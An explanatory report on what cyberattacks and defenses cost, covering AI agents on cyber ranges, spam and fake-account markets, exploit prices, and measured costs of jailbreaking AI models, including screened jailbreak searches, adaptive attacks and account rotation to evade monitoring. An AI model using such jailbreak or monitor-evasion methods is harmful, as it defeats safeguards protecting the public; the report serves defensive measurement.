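AI agents reduce the cost of both searching for flaws and carrying out the steps that follow. AISI measured the two together on Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, which simulates a company network with much better protection than The Last Ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says the range's designers did not plant any way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they spent five months on the range, built it with a security firm, and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) review the design.

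| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Besides running known hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. No model had completed The Last Ones until April 2026.

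These prices don't measure the cost of breaking into a real company. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which a customer would first have to defeat. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence about the cost of finding and using a route through an unmonitored network, but it doesn't test Gaynor's point about monitoring. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in such tests, partly because models may soon solve nearly all of the tests that lack them.

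Cheap attempts make monitoring less protective. Suppose each attempt costs $168 and has the 3.4% chance of success calculated above. An attacker would need 29 attempts on average, costing about $4,900, which is little compared with what a company's data may be worth. The defenders therefore have to make each failure cost the attacker more. They might cancel the password the attacker was using, or fix the flaw, so that the attacker has to search for another way in before trying again.

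If a company removes an intruder but leaves some of the intruder's work in place, the next attack may even cost less than the first. RAND's researchers saw one AI model use the progress that a different model had made against the same target, which saved it time and money.

Open-weight models can be cheaper still. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in earlier AISI tests, on individual tasks that both models could solve reliably, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. In one of the tests, open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. An attacker who can wait that long may pay far less for the same ability.

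Real products are still harder to break than one might expect from these prices. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware that nobody had weakened for the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

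### What AI agents have done to the cost of defense

Defenders can use the same AI abilities as attackers to find flaws first. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 bugs the organizers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real bugs the organizers had not known about and wrote patches for 11. The average patch took 45 minutes.

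DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares this with the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting bugs, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a proof that a bug exists, a patch or the correct assessment of a bug report, so it is not the cost of finding and fixing a bug. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted bug that at least one of them patched. Seven teams were searching the same code, so that figure is too high for a single defender, whose cost probably lay between $152 and $8,300. AI models have also improved a great deal since the final in August 2025.

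A defender can also stop earlier than an attacker, because repairing a flaw doesn't require developing a dependable exploit or getting through a network unnoticed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that AI reduces the cost of things defenders can use directly, such as a small test that reproduces a bug, a draft fix or a report that a program's maintainers can act on.

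Anderson's example suggests that cheaper testing could help the defender more than the attacker, even if both get the same discount. Suppose AI lets Paddy and Brian each do a thousand times as much testing. Paddy now finds about 1,000 bugs a year instead of one. But Brian has 10 billion hours of testing, enough to find half of the million bugs in the first 25 days and all but about 45 by the end of the year. By then, there is less than a 5% chance that Paddy has found even one bug that Brian has missed. Brian was at a disadvantage because he could find only a small fraction of the bugs, and with enough testing he can find nearly all of them.

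This works only if Brian keeps his lead in testing and programmers don't add new bugs as fast as he finds the old ones. It also assumes that finding a bug is as good as fixing it on every computer that runs the product, which is unrealistic with a million bugs to fix.

### Who checks and installs the patches?

Anderson anticipated something like this in 2001, with an example in which Brian sends Microsoft so many bug reports that the company starts to ignore them. AI can now produce reports in similar numbers, and many are wrong. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a language model can write a plausible but false bug report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. Anyone with access to a model can therefore waste a great deal of maintainers' time.

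Maintainers can't simply accept the patches either, because an attacker may have hidden a new vulnerability in one of them. The same paper cites research in which this kind of attack cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defenses detected only around 62% of the malicious changes. Careful human review is therefore still necessary. If an engineer needed one day to check each fix, Brian's million fixes would take about 4,000 years of work.

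Organizations then have to install the patches, which can itself cause problems. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that this work is hard to automate because a defender's AI often lacks the clear signal of success that an attacker's AI gets when an exploit works. Mistakes also tend to do more harm to the defender. An attacker whose attempt fails can usually try something else, but a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of its business, which may be as damaging as the attack the company was trying to prevent.

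Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarizing threat information for human analysts. For riskier jobs, defenders using the NCSC's framework assess an action's reach, potential harm, predictability and reversibility, and how critical the affected system is. A company might let an AI block one suspicious login, which a person can quickly undo, but require approval before it changes the software on every server.

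By autumn 2026, AI was clearly finding flaws faster, and defenders had so far gained much of the benefit. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received patches for more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

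That could mean defenders are reaching the flaws first, or only that attackers have been slower to adopt the new tools. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne expected the pause to end, and warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Every published patch also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs, so organizations that are slow to install it may be in more danger than before its release. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells them to prepare now for a surge of patches that will address decades of neglected flaws.

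## What happened when defenders raised attackers' costs?

Online criminals buy much of what they need from one another, often at advertised prices. Researchers can buy the same things and track how prices change when a company improves its defenses. This lets them measure the work factor in dollars, which Saltzer and Schroeder expected to be very hard to do for computer systems.

### Closing the bank accounts behind spam

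Most spam is advertising, and around 2010 most spammers advertised online shops that they did not run. These shops sold drugs, replica watches and pirated software, and typically paid the spammer a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale. Each shop needed a domain name, a web server and a bank that would accept card payments. Taking away any of these stops sales until the shop replaces it, so a defender should go after whichever is hardest to replace.

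To find it, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam and worked out which shops the links led to (*Click Trajectories*, 2011). They then bought goods from the shops with prepaid Visa cards, whose records showed which bank had received each payment. The table gives their estimates of what a shop would need to replace each resource.

| Resource | Cost or delay of replacing it |
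|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Hijacked computer that relays web traffic | 0.5 to 20 cents |
| Rented server whose owner ignores complaints | From $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Several days or weeks, plus setup fees |

Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domain names, but a shop could easily switch to another registrar. Few banks, however, would knowingly take this kind of business. A defender could also identify a shop's bank with one small purchase, much faster than the shop could find a new bank. Levchenko and colleagues called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

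Brand owners put the idea into practice in late 2011. They bought counterfeit versions of their own products, identified the banks and complained to the card networks, which could fine a bank that kept the account open. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the results in *Priceless* (2012). Over two years, they attempted 676 purchases from 40 sales programs, the organizations that ran the shops and paid the spammers, and compared these purchases with about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

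The next table shows what happened to the first purchase they attempted from a program after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Accounts that went out of use | Payment went through the same bank | Payment went through another bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
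| Software, complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints against pharmacies mostly made them change banks. Complaints against software sellers seem to have stopped sales more often, although 16 accounts are too few for a precise estimate. Because the table counts accounts rather than sellers, a seller that lost three accounts in a row and then gave up would appear as two moves and one stop. The figures therefore understate what persistent complaints can do.

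Many software sellers gave up. One large manufacturer had pursued all the programs selling pirated software and each new account they opened, so even banks that specialized in risky customers had little reason to accept them. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that the business was coming to an end, and a week later that all the programs had closed. But two programs kept their banks by removing the manufacturer's products from their shops, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it.

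The pharmacies had more money and adapted better. Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to avoid trademark complaints. Others tried to screen out undercover buyers by asking new customers for identity documents, which also drove away real customers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Many pharmacies disguised their payments as purchases of groceries or cosmetics. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one. A false code breaks the card networks' rules, so many banks would close the account as soon as they noticed.

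Moving to another bank could be expensive. Banks that accept high-risk shops commonly withhold 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A program that lost its account could also lose this money, in many cases more than $1 million. The defender's purchase cost a few tens of dollars, although someone also had to pursue the complaint.

The same method has worked against other criminal businesses. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that flood websites with traffic for a fee and found that interfering with their payment accounts could limit what they did and make accepting payments riskier.

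### Why a CAPTCHA can work even if anyone can pay to pass it

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading distorted letters, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. A spammer's program can get past it by sending the picture to a service that pays a person to type the answer. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested eight of these services for about five months, sending each a CAPTCHA every five minutes. Most services got 86% to 89% of the CAPTCHAs right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

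Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs was cheap and getting cheaper. Workers commonly earned as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, but by 2010 many earned $0.75 and some only $0.50. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand, depending on the service. At the lowest price, a million answers cost $1,000, so CAPTCHAs did not keep spammers out.

They did make each fake account slightly more expensive, which can be enough if the website has a second defense. Motoyama and colleagues used an earlier estimate that each spam message advertising drugs earned about $0.00001. A CAPTCHA that costs $0.001 to solve therefore pays for itself after about 100 messages. If the email provider closes the account after 50 messages, the spammer loses money, even though the CAPTCHA itself never stopped anyone. (The estimate came from spam sent by other means, which filters block more often, so the true break-even point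 may be lower.)

At the 2007 wage, the same account would have needed 1,000 messages to break even. As the price of solving CAPTCHAs fell, the provider had to catch spammers sooner. Stricter checks cost more to run and annoy more legitimate users, so it makes sense to save them for accounts that are close to becoming profitable for a spammer.

In 2010, paying people to solve CAPTCHAs was usually cheaper than writing software to do it. Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that costs $10,000 to develop and gets 30% of the answers right. If human answers cost $0.50 per thousand, the program would have to solve 20 million CAPTCHAs, in more than 65 million attempts, before it became cheaper than paying people. A website could change the design of its CAPTCHA long before then. reCAPTCHA, a popular service, changed its images within weeks after a solver for it became public in December 2009.

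This advantage had largely disappeared by 2026, because general-purpose AI models can read distorted text and recognize objects in photographs. Attackers don't have to rewrite these models each time a website changes its pictures, so they no longer have to recover the cost of a solver from a single design.

AI can lower the price of CAPTCHA answers only slightly, because human answers were already cheap. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) put the price at $0.70 per thousand, with more than 95% of answers correct. When F5, a security company, tried working for a solving service, it earned about $0.40 per thousand, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day. At the 2014 price, even free AI answers would save an attacker less than a tenth of a cent per account. But a spammer who pays nothing for the CAPTCHA can profit from the first message, unless the account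 has other costs.

### The price of a fake account

Requiring a phone number can add another cost for attackers. By 2010, Google was asking for one when it noticed something suspicious, such as several new accounts from the same internet address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand, had become hard to find at any price.

Sellers later learned to get phone numbers in bulk. In a ten-month study, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, 2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined another 300,000 with Google's help. The Google accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand, while Yahoo accounts, which didn't require a phone, cost about $8 per thousand. During the study, the price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30% to 40%.

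The main reason was a way to get phone numbers almost for free. Thomas and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The seller solved one CAPTCHA to get a number from a free text-messaging service.
2. That number was enough to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, Google's internet phone service.
3. Each forwarding number could verify five Google accounts.

One CAPTCHA therefore produced 25 accounts. At $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs, the phone numbers for a thousand accounts cost about 3 cents. With SIM cards, which cost $140 to $420 per thousand, those numbers would have cost $28 to $84 if each card verified five accounts. Attackers used this CAPTCHA method for 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

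In January 2014, Google blocked numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited other internet phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. Account prices rose back to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used numbers from the carrier that had supplied 80% before. Sellers had found some new internet phone services and were using each number as many times as Google allowed.

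Google made fake accounts more expensive again but did not end the trade. The earlier drop in price also showed that a defense was failing, which Google could not easily have learned from sign-ups alone. The researchers recommended watching prices for early warning of such failures.

Others now do this on a much larger scale. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes a daily index of what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. The index covers every country and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification.

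Expensive Japanese phone numbers don't necessarily protect Japanese users, because an attacker can register Facebook accounts in the cheapest country and use them to post about another without many readers noticing. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, which makes foreign accounts easier to recognize. In the month before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They think people running influence campaigns were buying more local accounts. If so, attackers' costs rose temporarily without any improvement in the defenses.

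### Does an expensive exploit mean a secure phone?

Demand has a much larger effect on the market for phone exploits. Brokers buy ways to break into phones through flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about and resell them, mainly to governments. The most valuable are "zero-click" attacks, which work even if the phone's owner does nothing.

Advertised prices for iPhone exploits have risen a great deal. Fortune (2016) reported that the broker Zerodium had tripled its top offer for an iPhone exploit to $1.5 million. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* reports that by early 2026 the broker Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone and $5 million for one on an Android phone.

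Better security is one possible explanation for brokers' higher offers. Zerodium's founder said in 2016 that sophisticated exploits were about 7.5 times harder to achieve on the iPhone's new software than on Android. But brokers also raise their offers when their customers want more exploits. In 2023, Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its offer for exploits on either kind of phone from $200,000 to $20 million. Better security can't explain all of such a sudden hundredfold increase, and SecurityWeek reports that the company cited high demand.

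The number of sales could help separate the two explanations. If exploits become harder to develop, the price should rise and sales should fall, whereas if more governments want them, both should rise. Brokers don't publish their sales, so outsiders usually see only the prices.

Comparing one broker's prices for exploits of two phones helps a little, because a general increase in demand should raise both. In September 2019, Zerodium for the first time offered more for an Android exploit ($2.5 million) than for an iPhone exploit ($2 million). CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) gives improved Android security as a possible reason, and notes that the price of one type of iPhone exploit fell by $500,000. Security Affairs quotes Zerodium giving the same reason for the Android price, but the company attributed the iPhone cut to "market trends". That could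 mean the iPhone had become easier to attack, or that Zerodium's customers already had enough iPhone exploits.

The advertised figures are also offers, not records of sales. If someone accepts $7 million for an exploit, it probably cost less than that to develop. If nobody accepts, the cost may be higher, or the few people who could do the work may not want to sell to that broker. Brokers may also make very large offers partly to attract attention.

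Manufacturers pay much less than brokers for the same kind of discovery. ForkLog reports that Google paid about $17 million for all bug reports in 2025, and that its record payment for an Android exploit was $605,000 in 2022. Much of the difference arises because a manufacturer repairs the flaw, while a broker keeps it secret so that the exploit keeps working. The broker's price therefore reflects how useful the exploit is to the buyer as well as how hard it was to develop.

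Even so, a price in the millions excludes most attackers. A thief who wants to empty one person's bank account won't spend $5 million to do it. A government can use the same $5 million attack on 1,000 people, which costs only $5,000 per person, if the manufacturer doesn't find and fix the flaw first.

### Do attackers just go elsewhere?

People often object that costly defenses protect one target by sending attackers to another. Payment cards are the usual example. The magnetic stripe on an older card holds fixed data, so a thief who reads it once can make a working copy. A chip uses a secret key that stays on the card to calculate a new code for each purchase, so it is much harder to copy.

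After British banks introduced chip cards in the mid-2000s, thieves used stolen card numbers more often for online and telephone purchases, where no machine reads the chip. They also used cards with copied magnetic stripes in countries where shops still accepted them. Thieves clearly adapted to the chip, though online fraud would probably have risen anyway because online shopping was growing quickly.

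If all the fraudsters had switched targets and stolen just as much, the chips would have protected shops at the expense of online sellers and foreign banks. Similarly, if one homeowner installs an alarm and the burglar breaks in next door instead, the alarm may be worth its price to the owner without reducing burglary on the street as a whole.

But attackers usually earn less after moving. Suppose a thief makes $1,000 a week copying cards and could make $700 from online fraud. If chips make copying unprofitable, the thief switches and earns $300 less. Another thief, who could make only $200 a week online but more in a legal job, gives up fraud. Unless attackers had overlooked a better opportunity, displacement lowers their profits, and those who were barely making a profit stop.

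How much they lose depends on how good the alternatives are. Spammers could replace a domain name far more easily than a bank account. Russia's ban on registering accounts for other people provides a newer example of a cheap move. Sellers stopped offering Russian phone verifications by September 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, but vendors based in Russia went on selling verifications from other countries. (Someone whom one AI model refuses to help may also be able to switch to another.)

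Defenders can make it more expensive for attackers to move by closing off the alternatives at the same time. This seems to be why the campaign against pirated software, which pursued each new account, did more damage than the campaign against pharmacies.

Lower profits for attackers don't always mean less harm to victims. A burglar who can no longer get into houses might start robbing people in the street, which could bring in less money but hurt people more. An evaluation of a defense therefore has to include what attackers do next, not only the losses of whoever paid for the defense.

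### What prices can't measure

An attacker's real costs can rise even when advertised prices stay the same. When Twitter suspended millions of fake accounts in one operation, about 90% of the accounts that buyers received immediately afterward were already suspended. Sellers did not change their prices, so each working account cost buyers about ten times as much. Two weeks later, about half of the accounts were suspended on arrival, so the real cost had fallen to about twice its original level.

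Prices also exist only for things that people buy and sell. Spam and fake accounts have markets because many criminals need the same things repeatedly. The Cambridge researchers note that governments are hard to see in the data because governments often use their own equipment. Someone who attacks once, with skills and tools they already have, may not buy anything. Market prices are therefore better evidence about criminals who make a business of attacking than about spies or terrorists.

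Deterrence is even harder to observe, because nobody records the people who considered sending spam and decided it wouldn't be profitable. Even a failed purchase can be ambiguous. When a pharmacy refused an order from McCoy and colleagues, it might have lost its bank account, or it might have recognized them as investigators and kept selling to everyone else.

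## How much does it cost to defeat the safeguards on AI models?

Researchers can buy fake accounts, but to learn what a jailbreak costs they usually have to find one themselves. They have measured the cost in dollars and in hours of expert work, and by offering rewards. Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in a domain such as chemistry. Someone trying to make a weapon is likely to have many questions, and without a universal jailbreak might have to find a new jailbreak for each one.

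Finding a universal jailbreak is mostly a fixed cost. Once an attacker has one, each request costs only the usual price of an answer until the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it. If the search cost $1,000 and the jailbreak lasts for 500 requests, the search adds $2 to the cost of each request. The attacker can also share the jailbreak with others, who then pay nothing for the search.

### Testing 1,500 jailbreaks on four companies' models

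The most detailed prices come from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly well-known techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team tested them on the flagship models of four companies, using forbidden requests from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

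There were 72 requests in each domain, or 360 in all. Trying every candidate on every request would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers worked in three stages:

1. Each candidate faced eight requests in every domain. It went on to the next stage in the domains where it succeeded on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests, again with a pass mark of half.
3. The remaining candidates faced all 72 requests. A candidate that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

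The table counts the candidates that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 expert candidates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost per jailbreak is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI therefore spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

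Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random candidates worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert ones, even though the red-teamer had not tailored them to any particular model. The expert candidates worked best on the same models and in the same domains as the random ones, so they seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

A newer model is not always harder to jailbreak. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 resisted every candidate jailbreak, as did their successors. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, in which separate filters and monitors back up the model's refusals.

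FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The full results don't support this, because none of the candidate attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives an average of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. An automated system judged the answers, and a human check of 600 of them found that it had missed about 24% of the real successes. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests might score only about 69% and fail the final stage. The same check gives some support to the counts of zero, since none of the 200 answers checked from GPT-5.5 and an earlier Claude model was a real success.

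### What would a careful attacker spend?

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first one. They imagined an attacker with a limited budget who goes through the candidates in random order, first testing each one on eight requests. If it succeeds on at least half, the attacker tests it on up to 103 requests in total, which is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes.

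The expected cost is roughly

*a* × (8 + 95*s*) × *m* × *r*

where *a* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that pass the screening, and *m* is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through before one works. The last term, *r*, corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful candidates are all different, and rises as they become variations on the same idea.

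Suppose an attempt costs 3 cents, 4% of candidates pass the screening, one candidate in 100 works and *r* is 2. The attacker makes 11.8 attempts per candidate on average, and the search costs about $71. Without the screening, every candidate would need 103 attempts and the search would cost $618.

The correction for near-duplicates depends more on judgment than the other terms do. An attacker who draws candidates at random from FAR.AI's own pool will need the same number of tries on average, however similar the successful candidates are. Similarity matters more for an attacker with a different pool, which might not include the one idea that works.

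The estimates for each domain are as follows.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

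Most of these figures are well above the simple averages. In the cyber domain, for example, the estimate for Grok is $206, while the simple average is $24. The estimates also depend on how efficiently the attacker works. An attacker who skips the screening would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak of Grok, and $6,200 instead of $581 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same under all the assumptions the researchers tried.

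All of these estimates leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's tools. An attacker without the tools would also have to pay to build them, or search by hand.

### What ">$14,200" means

The entries marked ">$14,200" are cases where no candidate worked. A failed search limits how common working jailbreaks can be, though it can't show that none exist. Suppose that 1,000 random candidates all fail. If 0.3% of such candidates worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about 5%. This gives 95% confidence that the true share is below 0.3%, and that a random search would need at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works. FAR.AI converted a limit of this kind into a dollar amount.

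The result is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked and the average search cost $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within 35 candidates, spending at most about $1,500.

The figure also applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. A safe that resists 1,000 random combinations may still open quickly for someone who can feel the wheels through the dial. And because the limit is the same wherever the search found nothing, it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, or than Grok in biology.

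### Measuring the cost in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, but the time this took varied enormously.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
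| The same model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the experts jailbroke the older model with a publicly known method that worked on 98% of requests. They had to invent a method for the newer model, and it worked on 89%. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the cost of a jailbreak rose from about $33 to at least $1,400. A novice would probably need far longer, or might never succeed.

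The second comparison shows that a model's work factor depends on the kind of misuse. Developers often build extra filters for biological weapons and have weaker safeguards against other misuse. Biological misuse may also be easier to block without hindering legitimate work.

More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into them.

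### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

AISI's experts broke every system they tested, while four of the models FAR.AI tested resisted all 1,500 candidate attacks. The main reason for the difference is probably that FAR.AI used a fixed list and left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses each response to choose the next attempt. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them on every model and request would have cost too much.

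Both AISI and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI had updated its safeguards after AISI's attack, which may explain part of the difference. AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

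Adaptive searches also accounted for most of the successes in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which tried four families of automated attack on both models with 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest adaptive search got Opus 4.8 to comply with more than a tenth of the requests. Attacks that only disguised a request almost never worked. These results are consistent with FAR.AI's zeros because the study's successes were on individual requests in ten broad categories of harm, not universal jailbreaks for weapons or cyberattacks.

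Adaptive attacks no longer need an expert to guide them. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, reports that the method succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers and a filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. But it sets off many of the developer's alarms before it succeeds, so the researchers recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately.

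With this kind of monitoring, the attacker has to pay for accounts as well as computing power. If the developer closes an account after 100 alarms and the search sets off 100,000, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts. At 10 cents each, they add $100, which hardly matters. At $5 each, they add $5,000, and a developer that checks identity documents could make accounts much more expensive.

Developers also run automated searches for jailbreaks so that they can fix them. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, far more than the $14,200 in FAR.AI's table. As with Brian and Paddy, this lead in spending matters less the more jailbreaks there are left to find.

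### Results for newer models

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Google had replaced the models FAR.AI tested in July. The security company Gray Swan tests new releases as they come out, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with a forbidden request.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
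| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices, because an attack here doesn't have to be universal to count as a success. The rates are low, but not low enough to stop someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts are not independent, and attackers differ greatly in skill. In Gray Swan's public competition in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few tries, but the average success rate is still a poor guide to any one person's chances, because it is too high for most people and too low for the best.

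The success rate of attacks also varied by model, from 0.3% per attempt for the hardest to break (about 330 attempts per success) to 11.4% for the easiest (about nine).

### What safeguards cost the developer

A developer could make jailbreaks very expensive by refusing almost everything, so the attacker's cost is not very informative without a measure of the burden on legitimate users. Anthropic has published figures on both for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are input and output filters trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

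Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to produce detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

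An improved version came much closer to being usable. On 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of real users' requests and used 23.7% more computing power. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration of the system with eight levels of forbidden questions. After five days, people began to get past its safeguards. Four participants eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total.

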